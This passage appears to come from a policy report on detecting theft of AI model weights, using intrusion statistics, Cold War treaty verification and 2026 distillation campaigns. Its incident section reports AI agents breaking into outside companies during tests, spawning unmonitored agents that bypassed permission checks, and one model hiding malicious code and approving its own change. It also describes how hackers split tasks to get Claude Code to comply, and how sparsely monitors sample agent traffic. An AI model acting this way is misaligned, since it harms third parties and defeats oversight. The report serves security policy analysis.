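After four months, the stolen model has lost more than half its advantage over the thief's own models, and after eight months it is no better than they are. From 2019 to early 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that slower rate, the stolen model would have started with an advantage of only 2.2 times. Faster progress therefore makes a stolen model more valuable at first but also makes it outdated sooner.

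These ratios depend on the doubling time, which seems more reliable than METR's estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although one kind of error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. A 10 percent change in the doubling time would put the thief's initial advantage between about 4 and 5.5 times.

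### When ageing does not help

A stolen model's ageing protects the victim only if the thief needs the model to stay good. An intelligence agency looking for software flaws might need it for only a week. If one of those flaws let the agency into a foreign power company's network, the agency could leave itself a hidden way back in. The model would be out of date within the year, but the hidden access could last until someone found it. The victim of the break-in might be a different company from the one that lost the weights, and might even be in a different country. To prevent this kind of harm, the theft would have to be discovered before the agency completes its first search for flaws, which could be days after the copying.

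The benefits of a model's help with AI research can also outlast the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, infer that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

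Suppose a thief's own models already speed up its research by a factor of 1.3 and the stolen model raises this to 1.7. In three months, the thief's engineers would make as much progress as they would have made in about 3.9 months without it (3 × 1.7/1.3). The extra progress would carry over into the thief's next model. It would grow the longer the theft went undiscovered, at least until the thief's own models caught up.

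The real gain could be quite different. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A thief would probably gain less than Anthropic did from the same model, because it would have fewer chips for experiments and would have to keep the model secret from most of its own researchers. Most scientists on the Soviet bomb project likewise did not know that the stolen reports existed. Beria, who ran the project, distrusted the reports and used them mainly to check his scientists' results.

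## Espionage intrusions of 2025 and 2026 and how long victims take to notice

No theft of a frontier model has been confirmed, so the best guide to how soon a victim would notice one is the record of other break-ins. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates attacks for its clients and publishes statistics every year. Its most quoted figure is dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone discovers the intrusion.

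### Four months in the network

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours that the company spent investigating targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days each for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under false identities, and so start with a valid password. Mandiant thinks these two kinds of case explain most of the rise.

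Mandiant's median fell from 416 days in 2011 to ten days in 2023. Companies got better at spotting intruders, but ransomware also lowered the figure, because criminals who lock a company's files have to announce the attack to collect the ransom. The table shows the share of 2025 cases in which each party first told the victim about the intrusion.

| Who noticed or told the victim | All intrusions | Ransomware |
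|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

In 2024, victims found only 43 percent of intrusions themselves. A spy who copies model weights will not alert the victim with a ransom note, so 122 days is a better guide than 14 to how long AI theft might go unnoticed.

A dwell time of four months is half the usual estimate of the American lead. The thief could have been using a stolen model for that whole time or for much less of it, because dwell time starts when the intruder enters the network, and the copying may come much later. If a spy needed 100 days to reach the weights and the company found the spy on day 122, the thief would have had the model for about three weeks.

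Some intrusions last far longer than the median. In 2025 Mandiant investigated a series of break-ins by hackers who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives an intruder a hidden way back into a network. The break-ins had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average, which is longer than the American lead. The hackers put BRICKSTORM on equipment such as routers and the gateways staff use to connect from home. Most of this equipment cannot run the security software that companies install on laptops and servers.

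Google described the campaign publicly in September 2025. That December, American and Canadian cyber agencies attributed the use of BRICKSTORM to Chinese state hackers. The agencies reported that the hackers had entered one victim's network by April 2024 and that BRICKSTORM was still running there on September 3, 2025, about 17 months later.

A discovery that late may not reveal what the intruder took. Many companies delete their network logs after 90 days, so when they find an intruder who entered 393 days ago, the records of the first ten months are gone. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that these companies cannot tell how the hackers got in or how far they went. Some hackers also delete logs. An AI company in this position would know that a spy had been in its network but not whether the spy had taken the model weights. Its government could then accuse another state of the intrusion,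 but perhaps not of violating a pledge against theft.

### Intrusions that nobody finds

Mandiant can measure only the intrusions that somebody discovered, so its figures make defenders look better than they are. Suppose that spies break into 150 companies and 50 of the companies never find out. The statistics will describe the other 100. If the median among those is 122 days, 50 companies noticed within that time, which is a third of all the victims and not half. In general, if u is the share of intrusions that nobody ever discovers and F is the share of discovered ones that came to light by a given day, the share of all victims who knew by that day is

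(1 − u) × F.

Undiscovered intrusions also lower the self-detection rate. If a third of all intrusions stay hidden, a rate of 52 percent among the discovered ones means that victims found only about 35 percent of the total. Nobody knows the real share of hidden intrusions, u. Some are hidden only temporarily, since an intrusion that began in 2025 and is discovered in 2027 is missing from the 2025 figures but will appear in later ones.

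The sample is also biased in the other direction, because a company that removes an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire Mandiant. It therefore leaves out some of the best defenders as well as the worst. Leaving out the worst matters more for a no-theft pledge, because an intruder removed within an hour has probably taken nothing.

### Noticed, attributed and disclosed

Even a theft that the victim notices counts as a violation only if investigators trace it to a state and the company reports it. Let n be the chance that the victim notices the theft, a the chance that investigators can attribute a noticed theft to a state, and d the chance that the company discloses a theft it has noticed and attributed. The chance that the theft reaches a government as an attributed violation is then

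p = n × a × d.

If the three chances are 50, 60 and 50 percent, the combined chance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, so 85 percent of thefts would go unpunished. These numbers are invented, but none is especially pessimistic. By the earlier calculation for a thief who keeps everything, a 15 percent chance deters theft only if the penalty is at least 6.7 times the gain. If the government then acts on only half the cases that reach it, the penalty has to be more than 13 times the gain.

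This p also includes thefts noticed a year later. Nitze's definition requires noticing a theft soon enough to deny the thief the benefit. If one in five noticed thefts met that standard, the chance of an effective response would be at most 3 percent.

Improving only one of the three steps does not help very much. If companies noticed every theft, p would rise from 15 to 30 percent. Disclosing every theft they had noticed and attributed would have the same effect, while perfect attribution would raise p only to 25 percent. Disclosure is probably the easiest step to improve, since a legislature can require a company to report what it knows but cannot make it notice an intruder.

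### What a thief's own side can give away

Evidence of an intrusion can also come from outside the victim's logs. Outsiders alerted the victim to a third of the intrusions in Mandiant's sample, and some of them may have been watching the attacker rather than the victim. Similarly, codebreakers reading Soviet cables caught Fuchs after security officers at Los Alamos had missed him.

Someone inside the thief's government may also reveal a theft, even if the victim has not noticed it. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, began passing French intelligence thousands of pages on the Soviet programme for stealing Western technology, and he identified many of the officers who ran it.

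An American developer may also suspect a theft if the thief's product makes the same odd mistakes as the developer's own model, and it would then recheck its old logs. The evidence would be circumstantial, since distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can also reproduce those mistakes.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one of these routes exposes a given theft, whatever the victim does. The combined chance of exposure is then 1 − (0.85 × 0.90), or about 24 percent. The effect on deterrence could be larger, because an intelligence agency can test its tools against its target's security products to estimate whether it will be detected, but has no similar way to find out which of its officers is a spy like Vetrov.

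But evidence of this kind often arrives late, and a government may be unwilling to reveal it, as MI5 was in Fuchs's case. If an agent in Beijing told a president about a theft, the president could not make a convincing accusation without risking the agent's life.

### How well AI companies guard their models

In 2024 the RAND Corporation published a five-level scale for the security of model weights. A company reaches a level if it can probably stop the attackers described at that level, whether they break in over the network, enter the building or work through an employee.

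| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Rough budget of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled professionals working alone | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | $1 billion |

A theft that could save a country eight months of AI progress might well be one of its top priorities, so a company with a frontier model arguably needs level 5.

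On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. Faisal (2026) summarises the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither company fully met level 3 and that this was far too little against China.

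Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider cannot see how a company divides its network or what sets off its alarms. But the dispute is about whether Anthropic meets level 3, and the company does not claim it can stop the attackers who matter most for a pledge between states.

Anthropic had said so itself in August, in a 186-page report on the risks of its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from the security blog ai.rud.is, the company's protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel chains of "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer meets that higher standard.

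Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its maker released a fix. Most attackers needed only one such flaw, which is easier than building a chain of several.

Anthropic expects the problem to get worse because it keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, and because attackers' skill is growing faster than its defences. It also argues that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as it closes easier ways of extracting a model's abilities, such as signing up as a customer under a false name. A pledge that stopped distillation could have the same side effect.

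thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the same level of protection now covers an internal model stronger than anything Anthropic sells, whose theft would be "extremely bad".

Some of Anthropic's ten listed controls would help it notice a theft as well as prevent one, including limits on how much data can leave its servers, two-person approval for access to the weights, and monitoring for unusual activity. Outsiders cannot judge how well these work, because Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten controls without saying which six. RAND's scale rates only how likely a company is to stop a thief, so a company at level 3 might have anywhere from almost no chance to a good chance of noticing a state attacker it could not stop.

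Better protection would slow the companies down. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen's suggestions include cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees near sensitive information. A company that did all this alone would fall behind its competitors, while other people would bear much of the harm from a theft. That is a good reason for the government to require the companies to do more, as Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, believes it should.

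### What developers noticed late

A few people at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, and used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* confirms that nobody took weights or reached customers' data.

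Three months later Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. Zimmermann (2026), in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*, reports that Anthropic looked for such break-ins only after two OpenAI agents got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a mistake in an outside firm's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet.

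A smaller incident in the August report is closer to what a theft might look like. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers that held very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which skipped the usual permission checks and ran without monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Copying a file would not have disrupted those jobs, so it would not have been noticed this way.

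Anthropic has AI models read the records of what other models do inside the company. These monitors read everything from some common setups but only 0.2 percent of certain other traffic, which is where the July break-ins took place. If someone used an agent in that traffic for a theft that took 100 separate steps, and the monitors picked steps at random, they would have an 18 percent chance of reading at least one (1 − 0.998^100). The controls on the weights might still stop the theft.

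All these cases involve Anthropic, but that is weak evidence that its security is worse than its competitors', because Anthropic published most of the details voluntarily. The bias in Mandiant's statistics applies here too, since a company that reports its failures looks worse than one that has just as many but doesn't report them.

OpenAI did keep one intrusion from the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, lists the incident among the industry's lapses. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024. OpenAI's reasoning may have been correct, but the company made the attribution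 alone and then used it to decide against disclosure, so no government could check its judgment. The second and third steps of the calculation are therefore less separate than the formula implies.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but it counts the theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer would not have to report a spy who copied a model and used it quietly. The definition that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June for a broader law has no such condition and covers any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights out of the company. This definition would suit a no-theft pledge much better, though it would still apply only to thefts that the company had noticed.

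### When AI does the breaking in

In 2025, hackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got the model to comply by splitting the work into small tasks and presenting it as an effort to fix security flaws. A handful of the intrusions succeeded, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

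Mandiant blamed most of the breaches it investigated in 2025 on ordinary human and organisational failures, and did not regard AI as the direct cause. The models of 2026 are considerably more capable. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave several models internet access and ran one security challenge 122 times. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets that nobody had told it to attack. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into free software. It hid the code inside a genuine fix, registered its accounts through an anonymising network and used a second account to approve its own change.

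Speed may matter more than ingenuity in stealing model weights. A human team might need weeks to get from an employee's laptop to the servers that hold the model, and those weeks are the defender's best chance to stop the theft. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to work faster against more targets with fewer resources. If an AI agent could reach the servers in an afternoon and then copy a terabyte in about two hours, a company that noticed the intruder the next morning would already have lost the model, despite noticing far sooner than the median victim.

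AI could also make attribution harder. Investigators have often treated a large and skilful operation as a sign that a state was behind it, but this is weaker evidence when one person with a good model can run such an operation. Analysts also recognise hacking groups by habits such as working hours and favourite tools, and groups that use the same AI model may come to look alike.

Defenders have the same AI tools. An AI model can read every alert on a network, including the thousands a human team would never reach, and could notice that a server had sent slightly more data than usual every night for a month. How much this raises the chance of detection depends on how many false alarms people must check. In *AI Security Policy*, a working draft from July, ekr (2026) judges that AI favours attackers for now and may do so for some time.

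The hackers ran the attack on the 30 organisations through Anthropic's service, which helped the defenders because Anthropic could examine the hackers' requests to its model. A state that stole the model's weights could run the next attack on its own servers, where no American company would see the requests.

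## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the question of when small violations count

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The radar was ten storeys high and easy to detect, and nobody doubted that it was Soviet, but American officials argued for years over whether it mattered.

### Why the radar was in the wrong place

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Each country could defend two small areas, and after 1974 only one, with up to 100 interceptor missiles. The treaty also banned any "base" for a nationwide defence, which mainly meant radars.

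An interceptor needs a radar to follow the incoming warhead. The most useful kind is a large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can track many objects at once. The same radar can warn of an attack or direct the interceptors (battle management). The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In a letter sending the treaty to President Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that this would limit their usefulness for defending the interior. An inland radar facing across the country can follow warheads much closer to their targets than a coastal radar facing the sea, which cannot follow them after they pass over it. Interceptors can also protect an inland radar, whereas an enemy can attack a coastal one first.

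The rule also gave each side warning of "breakout", in which a country prepares while the treaty is in force, then abandons it and has a working defence before its rival can respond. American officials worried about this. The treaty did not limit how many interceptors a country could build and store, but a large radar takes years to build and satellites can watch the work.

### From discovery to dismantling

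The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced northeast across Soviet territory. Dewey writes that it went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look there. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* puts the delay at several years and attributes it to clouds and the long Arctic night.

Soviet officials said the radar would track satellites, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. But according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar*, the antenna's direction was poor for tracking satellites and ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. In an internal note of December 1986, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev (1986) conceded that the antenna faced the wrong way under the treaty.

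In September 1987 the Soviet government let three Democratic members of Congress, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the site with aides and two scientists. They spent four hours there, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reports that they found shoddy construction, no protection against a nuclear blast and at least two years of work left. They concluded that the radar did not yet violate the treaty. They could argue that the Soviet Union had not "deployed" an unfinished radar, but the poor construction had no bearing on its location or the direction it faced. The State Department replied that only dismantling the radar would settle the matter.

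Two months later, six senior Soviet officials set out possible deals in a memo, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (George Washington University). Moscow could freeze work at Krasnoyarsk if Washington did the same at a new radar in Fylingdales, England, which the officials considered a violation too. As a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

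In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" and that the leadership had taken four years to sort it out. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that Moscow had agreed to dismantle the disputed parts. Hafemeister mentions a plan to turn the site into a furniture factory.

### Did an unfinished radar matter?

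Reagan's advisers had debated the radar's importance at a White House meeting in July 1988. They all called it a serious violation but disagreed over whether to declare it a "material breach". Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on treaties, a material breach means violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. Declaring one would have allowed the United States to suspend all or part of the ABM Treaty.

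General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not consider a structure that might "someday" house a radar to be a material breach. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Herres argued that the Soviets would need time to calibrate the radar even after switching it on, and that they could break out of the treaty without it. The CIA's director, William Webster, thought the radar was still three to four years from working.

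Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and others wanted to declare a breach. Their main reason, according to a staff paper in Powell's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, was that the construction already done "erodes" the warning time the treaty was supposed to provide. In a Pentagon report of late 1988, officials estimated that the first sites for a new Soviet interceptor system could be ready only about two months after construction began. Carlucci sent that report to the White House in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci*.

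A breakout takes as long as its slowest part. If the radar needs r more years and the interceptors need i years, and the country works on both at once, its rival has a warning of

W = max(r, i).

Suppose a radar takes six years to build, enough interceptors take one year, and both can be built at the same time. Before work on the radar starts, the warning time is six years. It falls to three years when the radar is half built and one year when it is finished. Herres was right that the radar could not track anything in 1988, but by then the Soviet Union had shortened the warning time by building part of the radar.

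The same formula can also support Herres's view. The Pentagon counted eight other new large radars outside Moscow, all legal, and three were already working. If these radars could guide interceptors over most of the country, the Krasnoyarsk radar was not the slowest part of a nationwide defence to build, and removing it would have restored little warning time. The intelligence agencies agreed that the radars could technically provide tracking data but disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would rely on them for such a defence.

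They also disagreed about whether the Krasnoyarsk radar could manage a battle. Webster thought the Soviets had built it inland because the edge of the country in that region was wasteland. Twenty senators pointed out in a letter to Reagan that the inland site gave up at least six minutes of warning and was near missile bases. They took this as a sign that the Soviets meant the radar for battle management. Webster's explanation is simpler and fits the gap in coverage. But even if the Soviets chose the site to save money, the radar would have shortened the time needed for a breakout just as much as one built for a secret defence.

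Nitze opposed declaring a breach, telling the meeting that it would have no practical benefit and would tie the United States up in years of legal procedure. Two days before leaving office in January 1989, Reagan wrote in a diary entry quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* that there was no time left to declare a breach.

The United States had meanwhile refused to conclude any new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar came down, as the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) confirms. This refusal gave Moscow a reason to abandon the radar. Verification worked by Nitze's standard, because the United States found the radar years before it could operate and the Soviet Union never got to use it.

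### The "pattern of violations"

In January 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of an "expanding pattern" of violations or possible violations, covering seven matters. In its fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984), the administration argued that known violations do harm both through their military effects and by raising suspicion of undetected ones. William Graham, Reagan's science adviser, agreed with Herres in 1988 that the radar alone was not a problem, but considered it part of a long series.

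Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, presented six findings about missile defence. He found that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a clear violation. He called the evidence ambiguous on whether the Soviets had developed mobile components or ways to reload launchers quickly, and found too little evidence to judge whether they had made anti-aircraft missiles able to stop long-range missiles. The evidence on testing anti-aircraft and anti-missile equipment together was also incomplete, though he thought a violation probable. Finally, he found that all these activities together suggested that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" a nationwide defence.

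The first five findings all ended with almost the same conclusion, so each doubtful charge drew support from the others. Reagan also based his case partly on new radars on the Soviet border that he accepted were legal.

As an illustration, suppose there are four charges of Soviet cheating, each 40 percent likely to be true and independent of the others. The chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.6^4, or about 87 percent, but the chance that all four are true is 0.4^4, or less than 3 percent. The charges would be good evidence that the Soviet Union was cheating somewhere, but much weaker evidence for a plan that needed all four parts. A secret plan would make the charges more likely to be true together, but an analyst who assumes such a plan has already assumed most of the conclusion.

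Some officials and former officials thought the pattern mattered less than it seemed. Kenneth Adelman, the director of Reagan's arms control agency, said in 1985 that American security had "not yet suffered" from Soviet violations. The Los Angeles Times found that none of the 14 violations the administration alleged had done any damage so far, but thought Krasnoyarsk could be different because of the risk of breakout. An administration specialist also considered the radar different, because the Soviets could have complied with the treaty by building it on the country's periphery at somewhat higher cost. Halsted, who had worked at the arms control agency under President Carter, called the Soviet record quite good in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, with the radar as the one major exception. He thought most disputes came from vague treaty language.

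Reagan conceded that some of the violations were minor. Soviet underground tests had released radioactive debris beyond the country's borders, which broke the 1963 test ban but had "no apparent military significance". The Soviets had also built slightly more Backfire bombers than the 30 a year they had agreed to. But Reagan thought their refusal even to discuss the debris cast doubt on their sincerity. In December 1987 he went further and told Congress that no violation "can be considered to be a minor matter" (Reagan Library, 1987).

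One of the more serious charges turned out to be wrong. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded this limit several times. American analysts estimated the size of each explosion from its seismic waves. These waves travel better through the rock under the Soviet test site than through Nevada's, and the analysts corrected too little for the difference, so their estimates were too high. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that six agencies split three to three over the charge and Reagan broke the tie against the Soviets. George H. W. Bush dropped the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site.

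### Three ways to count

A government that judges each violation separately can miss a large amount of cheating. Suppose a violation is significant if it gives the violator ten points of military advantage, and a country commits four violations a year worth one point each. After five years it has gained 20 points, even though no single violation came near the threshold, and it could continue indefinitely.

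The victim could keep a running total, which would reach the ten-point threshold halfway through the third year. But a running total also adds up mistakes. Suppose an honest country does 20 ambiguous things a year, such as moving equipment near a test range, and analysts wrongly judge one in ten to be a one-point violation. The country would get two points a year and reach the threshold after five years without having cheated.

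The victim could count a charge that is 30 percent likely to be true as 0.3 of a point, but this works only if the probabilities are about right. Averaging many measurements reduces random errors, but not an error that affects every measurement in the same way. If analysts estimate the size of 25 tests with a random error of 20 kilotons each, the error in the average is 4 kilotons (20/√25). But if a bad correction makes every estimate 20 kilotons too high, the average is also 20 kilotons too high, and adding more tests makes the analysts more confident without making the average more accurate.

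Old charges could expire after a set period, so that an honest country would not accumulate them forever. The 1974 test treaty had a simple rule of this kind, under which one or two slight, unintended breaches a year did not count as violations. But a patient violator can use up the allowance in every period. If points expire after five years, a country can gain nine points every five years without reaching the threshold. Charges should therefore last at least as long as the advantage gained from the violation.

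A third rule counts only acts that shorten the time to a breakout, however small their immediate effect. The table compares the three rules over five years, on the assumption that the half-built radar is worth only three points so far.

| Case | Judge each act | Judge the total | Judge the time to breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty one-point violations | Misses them | Catches them in the third year | Misses them unless they speed up a breakout |
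| A half-built inland radar | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| An honest country facing ten false charges | Clears it | Wrongly condemns it | Clears it unless the charges concern a breakout |

The breakout rule suits the Krasnoyarsk case best, but it requires the victim to know which parts of a forbidden programme take longest. That can be hard to establish, as American agencies could not agree on how the Soviets would use their radars. The rule also draws attention to legal activities, since the eight permitted radars may have shortened a breakout more than the illegal one did. A government could sensibly use the running total to decide when to investigate or complain, since a mistake at that stage does little harm, and keep stronger responses for acts that bring a breakout closer.

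A no-theft pledge would need some way to add up small thefts, because a thief can take AI know-how in pieces. It would also need a rule about preparation. A spy may spend weeks getting hidden access to the servers that hold a model's weights, then need only two hours to copy the file. If the pledge banned only the copying, a state could prepare the theft without breaking its promise, and the victim would have only those two hours to detect the violation and respond before the theft was complete.

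## The distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026, or AI knowledge taken in pieces

Keeping a running total of small violations works only if each act counted is a violation. But a company that distils a rival's model may send it millions of questions that any customer could have asked, and pay for the answers. American developers and the US government spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of taking AI technology this way.

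### How paid answers turn into a model's abilities

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they train on its answers the student. For each word of an answer, the student computes how probable that word is, given the question and the words before it. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T),

where T is the number of words in the answer and p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the student gave them. After enough examples, the student writes similar answers to new questions of the same kind.

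Distillation can take surprisingly few examples. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

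The teacher can also score the student's work against a list of criteria. The student writes several answers to a problem, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored highest. A third method is to collect the teacher's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accounts linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek gave Anthropic's model Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine, step by step, the reasoning behind that answer.

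In one example Anthropic gives of the requests it saw, the customer tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A bank might well send the same request. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill.

### What the developers reported

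On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had also detected new ways of hiding this activity. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The table shows what Anthropic reported about each company.

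| Company | Exchanges | Main skills targeted | Evidence linking the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using software tools | Request data, infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

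In June Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a study by SCSP, an American technology policy group. That campaign was larger than the other three combined. It ran from April 22 to June 5, starting two months after Anthropic's first public accusation. SCSP cautions that all these counts are Anthropic's own allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

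Alibaba's alleged operators used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, averaging about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Sellers of such accounts also mix distillation with other customers' requests. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Suppose a service has ten million accounts, 25,000 of them used for distillation, and a detector flags 95 percent of the distillers and 1 percent of the honest customers. It will flag 23,750 distillers and 99,750 honest customers, so about four out of five alarms will be false. Investigators therefore need evidence that connects accounts, such as shared payment methods or synchronised timing.

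Still, every question passes through the developer's own servers, which gives developers an advantage they lack against hackers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Closing the accounts would have stopped further collection, but MiniMax could keep the answers it already had.

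### The memorandum and the advisory

On April 23, the White House took up the accusation in a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios and sent to the heads of government departments. It described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China, which used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and techniques for getting around the models' safeguards. Kratsios conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times). The memorandum named no companies (Defense One, 2026). It promised to share intelligence with American developers and look for ways to hold distillers accountable, but imposed no penalties.

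A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI, the American signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought access through cloud providers, shared subscriptions and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from.

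The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development. They said it made development significantly faster and cheaper, but gave no figure for either in their summary. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the period they give would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. These errors do not refute the main charge, which Anthropic's account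 data independently supports, but they give the accused an easy reply, and a wrong accusation can itself do harm.

The agencies advised developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. With a detector like the one in the example above, most customers who got worse answers would be innocent.

### Breach of contract or theft?

China's embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. A foreign ministry spokesperson said the claims were groundless and smeared China's AI industry (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the dispute as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress.

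DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge, though its answer does not cover the Claude accounts. Its researchers told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its training text from the web would have included some AI output.

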